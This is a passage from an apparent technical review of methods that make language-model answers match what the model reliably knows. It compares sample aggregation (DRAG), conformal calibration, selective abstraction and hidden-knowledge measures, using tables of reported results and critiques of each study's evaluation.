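DRAG takes 21 model calls per question. Ellinger and Groh wanted a model to reach a similar answer in one, so they used merged samples for fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. For each question, they:

1. Merged the 20 samples into a shared answer, using the same 16-of-20 quorum.
2. Took suitable sentences from the model's own samples and replaced the date or place with the shared answer.
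3. Trained the model to produce these sentences, or to write "I don't know" when the samples shared nothing.

The film director David Lean died on April 16, 1991. Gemma's greedy answer was April 20, and all 20 of its samples agreed on April 1991. After training, Gemma answered "April 1991", although its training data included no questions about Lean.

Ellinger and Groh also checked whether the shared answers were responsible for the improvement. They trained a second copy of LFM on its own greedy answers, rewritten in the same way but without changing the level of detail. Its accuracy on dates fell from 14% to 13%, while a copy trained on shared answers to the same questions reached 58%. Training on short, tidy sentences therefore doesn't explain the gain.

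#### What the shared answers reveal

The shared answers roughly show how precisely each model agrees with itself. This table shows how specific the shared dates in the training data were, excluding "I don't know". The last column is the average utility of the merged answers to separate questions about dates, again multiplied by 100.

| Model | Day | Month | Year | Decade | Century | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
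| LFM | 5% | 5% | 34% | 16% | 40% | 16 |
| Ministral | 30% | 14% | 40% | 8% | 8% | 45 |
| Qwen | 56% | 7% | 32% | 3% | 2% | 45 |
| Gemma | 59% | 12% | 25% | 2% | 2% | 26 |

As expected, the smallest model's sampled answers usually agreed only on a century or a year, while those of the two largest usually agreed on a day. Gemma's merged dates were the most specific, so it would rank first on detail alone, but they scored well below those of Qwen and Ministral because more of them were false.

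The chemist Harold Urey, for example, was born on April 29, 1893. Gemma's greedy answer was January 29, 1898, and all 20 of its samples gave the year as 1898. After training, it answered "1898", which is less specific but still wrong.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for errors this stable. In the paper's example, a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it has learned a strong link between the two names. The researchers had two open models complete factual sentences, then blocked information from the subject's name inside each model and measured how much the output changed. Some wrong answers depended on the name more than correct answers did on average. The models seemed to produce these errors by the same process they used to recall facts.

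Errors that relied on the name made up 14% of Llama-3-8B's answers about the most popular subjects, but only 1% of those about the least popular. They may therefore be especially common on a list of famous people. Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to refuse questions it had got wrong. It learned to refuse only 33% of the questions where its error had relied on the name, compared with 82% of those where it had made other errors.

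#### What training gained and lost

Ellinger and Groh report utility both with and without the penalty for errors. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, which makes it possible to reconstruct what changed:

| Model and subject | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | 1% → 30% |
| LFM, places | 31% → 48% | 65% → 8% | 4% → 44% |
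| Ministral, dates | 38% → 69% | 61% → 10% | 0% → 20% |
| Ministral, places | 44% → 32% | 56% → 6% | 0% → 62% |
| Qwen, dates | 61% → 70% | 39% → 19% | 0% → 10% |
| Qwen, places | 40% → 65% | 59% → 18% | 0% → 17% |
| Gemma, dates | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | 2% → 2% |
| Gemma, places | 59% → 61% | 40% → 39% | 1% → 0% |

The three smaller models made far fewer errors, partly by giving coarser answers and partly by abstaining. On dates, they scored higher after training than with DRAG, though Qwen's score was only slightly higher. After training, Ministral declined to answer 62% of the questions about places and answered fewer correctly than before, but its utility still rose because it was hardly ever wrong.

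Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, training lowered the score on places for all four models. A user who can easily check an answer might prefer the untrained Ministral, which named the right place more often.

### Training towards finer answers

Training can also push a model to be more specific. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) is motivated by the concern that a model may give a true but vague answer when it knows a more specific one, such as "the United States" for Obama's birthplace instead of Honolulu or the hospital. Its examples come from GRANOLA-EQ and two sets of questions that each have several correct answers.

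In the first stage, the model answers a question. If the answer is right but coarse, the model trains on the next finer reference answer. If it is wrong, the model trains on "I don't know". In the second stage, the model receives a reward of $1/\sqrt{j}$ for a correct answer at level $j$, where level 1 is the finest, so a correct second-level answer gets about 0.71. The reward is 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error.

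On GRANOLA-EQ, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 61% to 75% and its informativeness from 53 to 64. On TriviaQA, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 54% to 70%, but the share of all questions it got right fell from 54% to 47%.

InFact's training examples are true if the reference answers are, but they can be more specific than anything the model knows. For example, a model that has learned only that someone was born in London trains on "Clapham", which may teach it to guess districts. The dates in Ellinger and Groh's training examples can be false, but they are never more specific than those the model gives repeatedly.

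Cohen and colleagues looked at 200 of the trained model's mistakes. The original model had also been wrong in 84% of these cases. In another 13%, the trained model's answers were much longer, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat length as a sign of detail.

### Authors, spouses and generic answers

Ellinger and Groh also tested whether their training carried over to other questions. One set, from GRANOLA-EQ, covered authors, spouses, owners and record labels, none of which had appeared in the training data.

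Answers like these have no fixed levels of detail, so it is harder to tell which of two is more specific. One measure used in the test was Granuscore, a program by Ellinger and colleagues that scores text from 0 to 100, with lower scores for finer detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. The program uses a language model that represents general concepts near the centre of a mathematical space and specific ones further out. It correctly ranks two answers to the same question by specificity 89% of the time.

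On four other sets of questions, Ellinger and colleagues found that wrong answers were slightly more specific than correct ones on average (66 against 70). This fits the idea that models often give more detail than they know. But the questions that models got wrong also had much more specific reference answers, so those questions may have been harder.

Granuscore alone matched human judgements of whether a trained model's answer was finer than, coarser than or equal to the original model's in only 58% of cases. Ellinger and Groh therefore combined it with word count, which raised agreement to 70%. They also used a language model as a judge, which reached 75%. By both measures, the trained models were more likely to give a coarser answer where the original model had been less confident.

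To see whether the new answers contained anything useful, they compared them with generic ones such as "*Henriade* was written by an author" or "Paul Gross was married to someone". A model won the comparison only if its answer was both correct and more specific. These are the results before and after training:

| Model | Correct | Correct and more specific than the generic answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
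| LFM | 7% → 38% | 7% → 33% | 93% → 48% |
| Ministral | 12% → 36% | 12% → 34% | 88% → 58% |
| Qwen | 20% → 53% | 20% → 33% | 79% → 44% |
| Gemma | 25% → 36% | 25% → 32% | 24% → 61% |

Qwen's accuracy rose by 33 points, but 19% of its answers after training were true but uninformative, such as "an author". Without those answers, the gain is about 13 points, so counting every true answer would greatly overstate what the training brought out. The other three models gave far fewer uninformative answers.

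Gemma had a different problem. Training cut its abstention rate on these questions from about half to 3%, and most of the new answers were wrong. The language-model judge's comparison favoured the original Gemma in 1,103 cases, and in 916 of them training had replaced an abstention with an error.

The training data probably contributed to this. Gemma's samples about famous people nearly always agreed on something, so only about 2% of its training examples on dates and places were "I don't know", compared with 22% for LFM. Gemma may have learned to always answer, which works poorly for questions about obscure books and record labels. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the 16-of-20 rule may also have encouraged Gemma to answer when its samples disagreed.

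An answer that beats a generic one isn't empty, but it may still be an educated guess. Before training, LFM named Jean Racine as the author of *Henriade*, which is by Voltaire. After training, it answered "a French author", which is correct and more specific than "an author", but the French title alone could have suggested it. Qwen replaced a false name for Paul Gross's wife with "a Canadian actress and producer". Gross is a Canadian actor, so a model that knew only that could have guessed most of the answer. A stricter baseline would include whatever a model could guess from the name or title, and would credit LFM only for knowing more than "a French author".

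## Setting the required agreement from data

Ellinger and Groh required 16 of 20 samples to agree for every model they tested. With this threshold, Gemma's merged dates were false more often than Qwen's. Conformal Linguistic Calibration, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses questions with known answers to set how much agreement to require.

### Widening the most frequent answer

Jiang and colleagues draw 100 samples per question. A language model lists the distinct answers, and a program assigns each sample to the one it most resembles. The method starts with the largest group of matching samples and adds the nearest groups until the set covers enough samples. This coverage threshold is a number from 1 to 100. A language model then writes one claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes the others.

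In an example from the paper, a model is asked which US city is the largest. Its sampled answers are Los Angeles, New York and Chicago, with Los Angeles the most frequent. That answer is wrong, since New York has more people, but merging it with New York gives the broader claim "a coastal city", which is true.

Raising the threshold moves the method from majority voting to aggregation. If the threshold is no higher than the size of the largest group, the output is the most common answer. At a threshold of 100, the claim has to cover every sample, as in DRAG. The same threshold applies to every question, but it affects the output more when the samples disagree. At a threshold of 70, for example, an answer that 85 samples share stays as it is.

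DRAG doesn't try to exclude the other answers. Suppose the 100 samples are 40 Hamburg, 30 Berlin, 25 Bonn and 5 Vienna. With a threshold of 60, the set might be Hamburg and Berlin. "A German city" covers both but also Bonn, so to exclude Bonn the claim would have to be something like "one of Germany's two largest cities". With a threshold of 90, Bonn joins the set and "a German city" fits.

The written claims only roughly match the sets of answers they are supposed to cover. One of the researchers checked 53 claims by hand, marking which sampled answers fitted each one. The marked answers included 91% of the answers in the claims' sets, and 81% of the marked answers belonged to the right set.

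### Why nearness comes before frequency

An image classifier can build a set of likely labels by adding them in order of probability, which keeps the set small. Jiang and colleagues need a set that one claim can describe, so they add 2019 before 2016 in their Brexit example.

A drawback of this order is that the method would add 2016 last even if it were the second most frequent answer, and 2016 is the right answer if the question was about the referendum.

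The result also depends on how "near" is defined. Jiang and colleagues found that standard numerical measures of text similarity often misjudged distances in space, time and number, so they asked a language model to choose the nearest answer. In an example from their prompt, the set already contains the poet W. B. Yeats, and the next choice is Agatha Christie rather than Benjamin Franklin or Napoleon because she was also a writer. Grouping people by occupation will tend to produce claims about occupation, whether or not that is what the model knows best.

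The method estimates how many groups of average size it needs to reach the next target, and adds that many at once. Adding one group at a time would take many model calls. In a check on 500 questions, 20 samples produced an average of 8.7 distinct groups, and 100 samples produced 24.5.

### Choosing the threshold with Learn-Then-Test

A tester could try several thresholds on questions with known answers and pick the lowest one with an acceptable error rate. But that threshold might have done well by luck. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) deal with this by running a statistical test for each threshold.

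Each test assumes that the threshold's true error rate is above the limit the tester has set. The tester counts the errors on the labelled questions and calculates a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing so few errors if the assumption were true. A small p-value is a reason to reject the assumption and accept the threshold.

This made-up example has 500 labelled questions and an error limit of 30%. The p-values use the formula that Jiang and colleagues chose from *Learn then Test*.

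| Samples covered | Wrong claims | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 (20%) | under 0.001 |
| 90 | 110 (22%) | under 0.001 |
| 80 | 120 (24%) | 0.005 |
| 70 | 130 (26%) | 0.07 |
| 60 | 140 (28%) | 0.48 |

A threshold of 60 kept errors below 30% on these questions, but a threshold whose true error rate was slightly above 30% could easily have done the same.

Running five tests raises the chance that a bad threshold passes by luck. If the tester accepts a 10% risk of choosing a bad threshold, the simplest correction divides that risk equally among the tests, so a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 0.02. The thresholds of 80, 90 and 100 pass. Alternatively, the tester can fix the order of the tests in advance, start with the widest claims and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 10%, so 70 passes too. The tester would choose 70 because it gives the most specific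 claims.

Simpler methods assume that covering more samples never increases the error rate. Jiang and colleagues couldn't rely on this because a language model writes each claim separately and could add a false detail to a broader one. Learn-Then-Test doesn't need this assumption, and it can return no threshold if even the broadest claims are wrong too often.

#### What the guarantee covers

If $\hat\lambda$ is the chosen threshold, $R(\hat\lambda)$ its true error rate, $\epsilon$ the limit and $\delta$ the accepted risk of a bad choice, the guarantee is

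$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

In the example, the tester has at least a 90% chance of picking a threshold with an error rate of 30% or less. That chance depends on which labelled questions happen to be drawn, and the error rate is an average over all questions of the same kind, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains.

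Neither number is the chance that a particular answer is right. If half the questions are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are hard, with a 55% error rate, the average is 30%. The guarantee still holds even though more than half the answers to hard questions are wrong. It may stop holding if the tester changes the model or the kind of question.

Merging also fails to remove errors that nearly all the samples share, unless the threshold is very high. If there are many such errors, Learn-Then-Test can only raise the threshold for every question, which makes other answers vaguer, including correct ones.

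*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes another limit on methods that return a set of sampled answers. For some questions none of the samples is correct, so the error rate can't go below a certain level. A vaguer claim can partly avoid this limit, as "1958" does for Mark Bils.

### Tests on SimpleQA and Natural Questions

Jiang and colleagues drew their samples from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and used GPT-4o to write the vaguer claims. They tested the method on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions according to *HalluLens* (2025), and on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. For each dataset, they used half the questions to set the threshold and the other half to test it.

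One SimpleQA question asks where the Yiddish singer Pepi Litman was born. As the threshold rose, the answer changed as follows:

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Kiev | wrong |
| a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine | wrong |
| a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine | correct |

Making the answer vaguer didn't help until the claim covered the part of the country where Litman was born. That claim is less useful than the name of the city, but unlike "I don't know", it gives the country.

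Accuracy rose on both datasets as the claims covered more samples, and it stayed within the guaranteed range on the test questions. However, an earlier version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues gives error limits of 55% to 95% for SimpleQA, so even the strictest setting allowed more than half the answers to be wrong.

The researchers measured how much detail the claims lost by scoring how unexpected each one was given the question. "Kiev" is harder to predict than "a city", so it scores higher. The average score fell steadily as the threshold rose. They also tried prompting Llama to make its answer vaguer until its confidence was high enough. It often replaced a name with "someone" or "something", even when a more specific answer would have met the target.

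Jiang and colleagues also used the same samples to compare their method with a system that abstained unless the largest group was big enough. On SimpleQA, their method's vaguer claims were right much more often than the answers this system still gave. But the comparison treats abstaining on 60% of questions as equivalent to giving claims that cover 60% of the samples. Those are different losses, because the abstaining system still gives specific answers to the other 40% of questions.

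Accuracy on the test questions was close to the guaranteed minimum. This doesn't show that the method avoids trivially true answers, though Jiang and colleagues take it as a sign that it does. If 40% of the claims were "somebody" and the rest were false, accuracy would be 40%, and the guaranteed minimum could be just below that.

### The comparison with GPT-4o

Jiang and colleagues write that their method lets a small model beat GPT-4o on SimpleQA "by answering less specifically". That qualification matters because their grader doesn't penalise vagueness.

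The modified SimpleQA grading prompt counts any answer consistent with the reference as correct. It instructs the grader to accept "Something" when the reference is "Lion", "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, and "2004, 2005" when the reference is 2004. A program that answered every question with "somebody", "somewhere" or "some time" would score nearly 100%.

The quoted GPT-4o score of 38.2% comes from the original SimpleQA test, in which a correct answer had to contain the whole reference answer. GPT-4o would presumably have scored higher if it too had been allowed to give vague answers and been graded leniently. Llama's result also depended on GPT-4o, which wrote the claims for Llama and may have added some of its own knowledge.

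The test may also have disadvantaged GPT-4o, because Wei and colleagues used answers from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to find questions that were hard for it. This may not matter much, since *HalluLens* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different company, also scored below 40%.

The experiment therefore shows that Llama's accuracy rises when its answers become vaguer, but not that Llama knows more than GPT-4o. A fair comparison would use the same grader for both models, compare their accuracy at the same level of detail, and include a baseline of generic answers like those Ellinger and Groh used.

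*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes a related criticism of guarantees that count any admissible answer as correct, because such answers can still be incomplete or misleading. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to do the rewriting in one step, and some of its outputs show this problem. Asked for a version it was confident in, the model changed the claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals to say that the number was "a positive integer". It changed "Tadashi Imai died in 1999" to say that the date of his death is uncertain or not specifically known. This second answer is worse than "I don't know", because it is false if the date is on record.

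### SelfReflect and the answers that merging discards

A merged answer keeps only what the samples have in common, which can be very little. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model that is asked for the main city of France and usually answers Paris, but sometimes Toulouse or Marseille. Merging all the samples gives the trivial answer "a city in France". They would prefer a reply saying that the model is 75% sure it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille.

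They developed a score, SelfReflect, for how well such a summary conveys the whole distribution of answers. It hides a word in a newly sampled answer and has a second model, the judge, fill it in twice, once given the summary and once given 50 samples. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the judge should give each possible word the same probability both times. The score is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over many words and questions, so lower is better.

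The score distinguished good summaries from ones with altered facts 99% of the time. It ranked good summaries above versions missing some possibilities or details 93% of the time.

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 20 models on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Here are the scores for four of them, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Greedy answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
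|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 107 | 106 | 105 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |

Summarising 20 samples beat the greedy answer for 19 of the 20 models and made no difference for the smallest. Asking a model to describe its possible answers without showing it any samples usually made the score worse. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that no method without sampling beats the greedy answer, although three of the smaller models in their results did improve, but only by one or two points.

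The greedy answer is hard to improve on partly because models often give the same answer in every sample. Gemma 3 27B did so for 71% of the questions, and for those the greedy answer is already the best summary.

When a model wrote a summary without seeing its samples, it often listed alternatives it wouldn't give as answers. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries mentioned several possibilities for 85% of the questions where its samples disagreed, but also for 67% of those where they agreed. So asking a model what else it might have said can't replace repeated sampling.

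Training didn't solve this either. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of sampled answers, but its scores improved only on its training questions. Ellinger and Groh's models did learn to give coarser answers about people who weren't in their training data. Learning how specific to be may be easier than learning to list the alternatives, although the two studies used different models and measures.

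SelfReflect measures whether a summary is faithful to the samples, not whether it is true. A faithful summary of Gemma's answers about Harold Urey would give the wrong year of birth, 1898. The score also doesn't reward brevity. Kirchhof and colleagues note that 50 samples pasted together would probably score very well.

On Natural Questions, summaries of samples contained the correct answer 76.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for greedy answers. Some of that gain may come from naming more candidates, since summaries of 20 samples were about twice as long as greedy answers. A summary that names several candidates is also harder to grade than a merged answer. "Probably Paris, but possibly Toulouse or Marseille" contains the right city and two wrong ones, so the tester has to decide how much credit to give it.

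## Aggregation in answers that contain many claims

Sampled answers to a question about a birth date are easy to compare because each one gives a date. Biographies are harder to merge because each sample contains only a selection of facts, and two samples can both be entirely true while sharing few of them. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and lists of facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements. The samples for one prompt together contained about three times as many distinct claims as a single response, so on average a claim appeared in only about a third of the samples.

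The unanimity rule works poorly for answers that contain many claims, because a sample can omit a fact the model knows. If a model knows someone's birthplace perfectly but mentions it in only 60% of its biographies, five samples will all mention it only 8% of the time. A merge that keeps only what every sample implies will therefore usually drop the birthplace. A merge that keeps everything compatible with the samples will include it, but will also include an invented detail that appears once if no other sample contradicts it. The difference between these two meanings of "consistent", implied by every sample and compatible with every sample, rarely matters for dates but matters a great deal for biographies.

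### What silence about a fact means

The usual first step is to split the text. In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that long responses look misleadingly similar when compared whole. In their example, a model's samples mostly agree that Ramesses IV was the third pharaoh of Egypt's 20th Dynasty but give different dates for his reign. Checking each sentence against the other samples separates the consistent claim from the inconsistent dates.

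A tester then needs a rule for samples that don't mention the claim, and Bouchard and colleagues compared three. In the made-up example below, four of ten samples support a claim, one contradicts it and five don't mention it. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, for biographies by the five models.

| Rule | A silent sample | Score in the example | Ranking of real claims |
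|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | counts against the claim | 0.4 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Non-contradiction | counts as agreement | 0.9 | 0.63–0.73 |
| Contrasted entailment | is roughly ignored | 0.8 | 0.68–0.79 |

Counting an answer that omits a claim as evidence against that claim worked best for every model, on both biographies and the other topics. Models evidently repeat true facts more often than invented ones, so an omission is some evidence that the claim is false. But this rule gives a low score to any fact that a model knows but seldom includes in its answers, which is a serious fault in a measure of knowledge.

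A tester could make every sampled answer address a claim by turning the claim into a question and asking it several times, as Farquhar and colleagues did. In the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, this ranked the claims in biographies much less well (0.62–0.65), which they attribute to the questions. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", to which "comedian" and "writer" are also correct answers, so disagreement between answers doesn't indicate an error. A question about her date of birth would have only one correct answer.

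In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) drew 50 samples, grouped similar sentences, discarded the small groups and had the model summarise the rest. On questions with several correct short answers, ChatGPT's merged responses contained 44% of those answers, compared with 37% for a single response. The merged responses were also nearly twice as long, which gave them more room for correct answers.

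This method never makes a claim less specific. It represents each group by its longest sentence, so if sentences with different birth dates fall into one group, the summary may repeat one of the dates.

### Selective Abstraction

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, do make claims coarser, but they decide which ones by asking the model how confident it is. Their method, Selective Abstraction, edits a single response:

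1. The model splits its response into claims, each stating one fact about one thing.
2. It gives every claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim that scores below a threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and scores those too.
4. The finest version above the threshold replaces the claim. If no version passes, the claim is left out.
5. The model turns the remaining claims back into connected text.

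Let $a^{(0)}$ be the original claim, $a^{(1)}, a^{(2)}, \dots$ its coarser versions, $\kappa$ the model's confidence and $\theta$ the threshold. The method picks version

$$j^* = \min\{\,j \ge 0 : \kappa(a^{(j)}) > \theta\,\}$$

One of the prompts gives an example in which a claim about Marie Curie becomes less specific, from "was born in Warsaw, Poland" to "in Poland" to "in Europe". If the model gave these versions confidence scores of 70, 88 and 97, a threshold of 85 would select "in Poland", the most specific version that meets it. The threshold works like a quorum, but it applies to the model's stated confidence instead of the share of samples that agree.

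Goren and colleagues checked 582 of the coarsening steps by hand. In 96% of them, the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

Their example, a biography of the film director George Cukor written by the open model gpt-oss-20b, shows the effect of the threshold. "Unsupported" is the share of claims for which a fact-checking program found no support in Wikipedia.

| Threshold | Cukor's birth | Unsupported | Information kept |
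|---|---|---|---|
| None | August 4, 1899, in St. Paul, Minnesota | 70% | 100% |
| 75 | the 1890s, in St. Paul, Minnesota | 38% | 68% |
| 98 | the 1890s | 17% | 18% |

Cukor was born in New York in July 1899. At a threshold of 75, the method replaced the wrong birth date with the right decade but kept the wrong birthplace. It also kept August 11, 1993 as the date of his death, which is wrong by ten years. At a threshold of 98, it removed these errors but also most of the biography, and described Cukor at the end of his life as "an older adult".

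### How much information a claim carries

To calculate the last column, Goren and colleagues needed a measure that works for any claim. They ask how far a claim narrows down the things it could be about. If $E$ is the set of all things of the same type, and $E_c$ is the set of those that fit claim $c$, the information in the claim is

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

A claim that fits everyone scores 0, and one that fits a single person scores 1. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28, so changing London to England keeps about 70% of the claim's information. Coverage, the share of information kept, is the total score of the claims in the edited text divided by the total for the original.

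The new score fixes a weakness of the 2024 informativeness score, which rated "England" higher or lower depending on its position in a list of reference answers. But the new score depends on how completely Wikidata records people's lives. As a check, an AI agent with web access estimated the counts for 500 claims. The scores based on its estimates differed from the Wikidata scores by 0.135 on average, more than the difference between the scores for London and England. These errors largely cancelled out, so the measure is more trustworthy for a whole set of responses than for a single claim.

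### The comparison with DRAG

Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biography requests from the FactScore benchmark and 76 questions on a wide range of subjects from the LongFact benchmark. They first compared Selective Abstraction with deleting every claim below the threshold. Averaged over different levels of coverage, Selective Abstraction had a lower share of unsupported claims than deletion, by about 21% on FactScore and 13% on LongFact.

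They also adapted DRAG to long texts, with each model merging five of its own samples into one response. DRAG produces one text with one level of coverage, whereas Selective Abstraction can produce many by changing the threshold. The fair comparison is therefore at the same coverage. This table shows how much higher DRAG's share of unsupported claims was, in percentage points:

| Model | FactScore | LongFact |
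|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.70 | 30.69 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.69 | 19.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.36 | 14.04 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 36.85 | 40.64 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 25.25 | 25.59 |
| Average | 16.17 | 26.07 |

This version of DRAG did worse in all ten cases, though the gap was fairly small for the two gpt-oss models on biographies. Simply asking a model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty also beat DRAG, by an average of 12 points on FactScore and 10 on LongFact.

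#### Whether this counts against the original DRAG

The result is much weaker evidence about merging short answers. The adapted prompt keeps the ambiguous word "consistent". With long texts, this lets the model collect claims that appear in only one sample, which defeats the purpose of aggregation. Goren and colleagues note that some methods they compared produced texts with more information than the original response. DRAG could easily do this, since it draws on five responses.

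Merging is also much harder with long answers. Responses averaged 50 claims on FactScore and 61 on LongFact, so the model had to reconcile 250 to 300 claims in one step. The original aggregator compared only short answers, and its prompt included worked examples, which the long-text prompt lacks. Ellinger and Groh's small models sometimes failed to merge even single dates, so some of DRAG's errors here may well come from faulty merging.

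Five samples are probably enough to judge individual claims, since Bouchard and colleagues found almost no improvement in their rankings beyond that number. A better adaptation would work claim by claim, collecting every statement about a person's birth, merging those by the short-answer rule, and then doing the same for the person's education, jobs and so on. The quorum could count only the samples that mention the topic, with a minimum number of mentions so that a detail found in one sample wouldn't be treated as unanimous. Goren and colleagues didn't test such a version.

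The Selective Abstraction paper rejects DRAG, the original approach, partly because sampling makes it "impractical for long, open-ended generation". But Selective Abstraction can take more model calls. DRAG with five samples takes six, while Selective Abstraction takes four, plus two for each doubtful claim. A biography with 20 doubtful claims therefore takes 44 calls, although many of them can run at the same time.

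Its edited responses aren't always better for the reader either. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, AI judges preferred the edited response in 58 and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model, they preferred the original 12 times and the edited version 3 times, often because the editing had removed detail without making the response clearly more accurate.

### Checking claims against evidence

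Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, use outside evidence to decide how specific each claim should be. Their method, compositional selective specificity, creates one less specific version of each claim. A scoring program estimates how well the evidence supports each version, and the method uses these scores to keep the original, replace it with the less specific version or omit the claim. For example, if the evidence confirms that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't confirm the year, the method removes the year. Like Jiang and colleagues, they use labelled examples to set the score thresholds for these choices, though without a full statistical guarantee.

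They ran it on GPT-5.4's responses to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. In their utility score, a supported claim scores 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form, an omitted claim scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores -1.

| Method | Claims kept | Supported | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.30% | 0.846 |
| Deleting doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.77% | 0.902 |
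| Keeping, coarsening or omitting | 11,085 | 98.65% | 0.913 |

The full method kept 93.8% of the original specificity, counting each coarsened claim as 0.6, which implies that it coarsened only about 260 claims and omitted 620. Deletion alone achieved more than four fifths of the improvement in utility, so coarsening helped only a little. There was less to correct than in the tests by Goren and colleagues, because over 92% of the claims were already supported. Huang and colleagues also extracted only about five claims per response, so the two sets of LongFact results aren't comparable.

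### What these scores measure instead of agreement

Agreement between samples shows what a model would say if asked again, while stated confidence shows how it rates a claim it has just been shown. Seeing the claim can itself raise the rating. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) illustrates this with a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. The model might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The shares of samples giving each year can't add up to more than 100%, because each sample gives only one year.

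They also compared the two kinds of judgement directly, using Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions with ten candidate answers each. For only 592 questions, the answer the model was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be correct.

Agreement seems to rank claims better than stated confidence does. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues on biographies, stated confidence scored 0.59–0.69 and agreement under the entailment rule scored 0.72–0.79. Goren and colleagues chose stated confidence after comparing it with scores based on token probabilities, but they had ruled out sampling from the start because they wanted a score for a single response.

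Stated confidence can still improve calibration. Wang and Stengel-Eskin divided the model's stated confidence in an answer by its total confidence across the competing answers, which would reduce each of Kang's two years to 50%. They then averaged the result with the share of samples that agreed. With ten model calls, this gave better-calibrated scores than agreement alone did with 100.

Stated confidence has another problem as a measure of how precisely a model knows a fact. The scoring prompt in Selective Abstraction instructs the model to give more general claims higher scores. If its confidence rises from "Warsaw" to "Poland", the model may be surer of the country, or it may just be following the instruction. When sampled answers agree about the country but not the city, the pattern doesn't come from an instruction.

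Outside evidence makes the final text more reliable but reveals even less about what the model knows. Suppose a model answers once that Mark Bils was born on March 22, 1958, and a reference work gives December 1, 1958. An editor with that reference can correctly shorten the answer to "1958". The result would be the same whether the model would give 1958 every time or say 1961 on the next attempt.

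## Knowledge that repeated sampling does not reveal

Voting and aggregation work only with answers that a model writes. A language model may also be able to recognise some right answers that it doesn't write, as people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tested this in three models by comparing the answers they gave with how well their internal states separated right answers from wrong ones. They call the difference hidden knowledge. In some cases, the right answer never appeared in 1,000 samples.

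### Ranking answers instead of producing them

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact by how well a model ranks possible answers. For one question, let $A$ be the correct answers (different wordings of the same fact) and $W$ the plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ uses information from the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge is then the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

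$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big(S(a) > S(w)\big)$$

Here is an example with made-up scores for Mark Bils's date of birth:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Score from internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 22, 1958 | no | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| December 1, 1958 | yes | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| May 19, 1958 | no | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| August 15, 1958 | no | 0.05 | 0.20 |
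| 1 December 1958 | yes | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. The probabilities rank "December 1, 1958" above the May and August dates and "1 December 1958" above none of the wrong answers, so $K$ is 2/6, or 0.33. The internal scores rank both correct answers above all three wrong ones, so $K$ is 1, which counts as full knowledge. A random ranking would average 0.5.

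The same model therefore has different amounts of knowledge under different scoring methods. It has hidden knowledge if a method that reads its internal states gives a clearly higher $K$, averaged over many facts, than any method that uses only its output probabilities.
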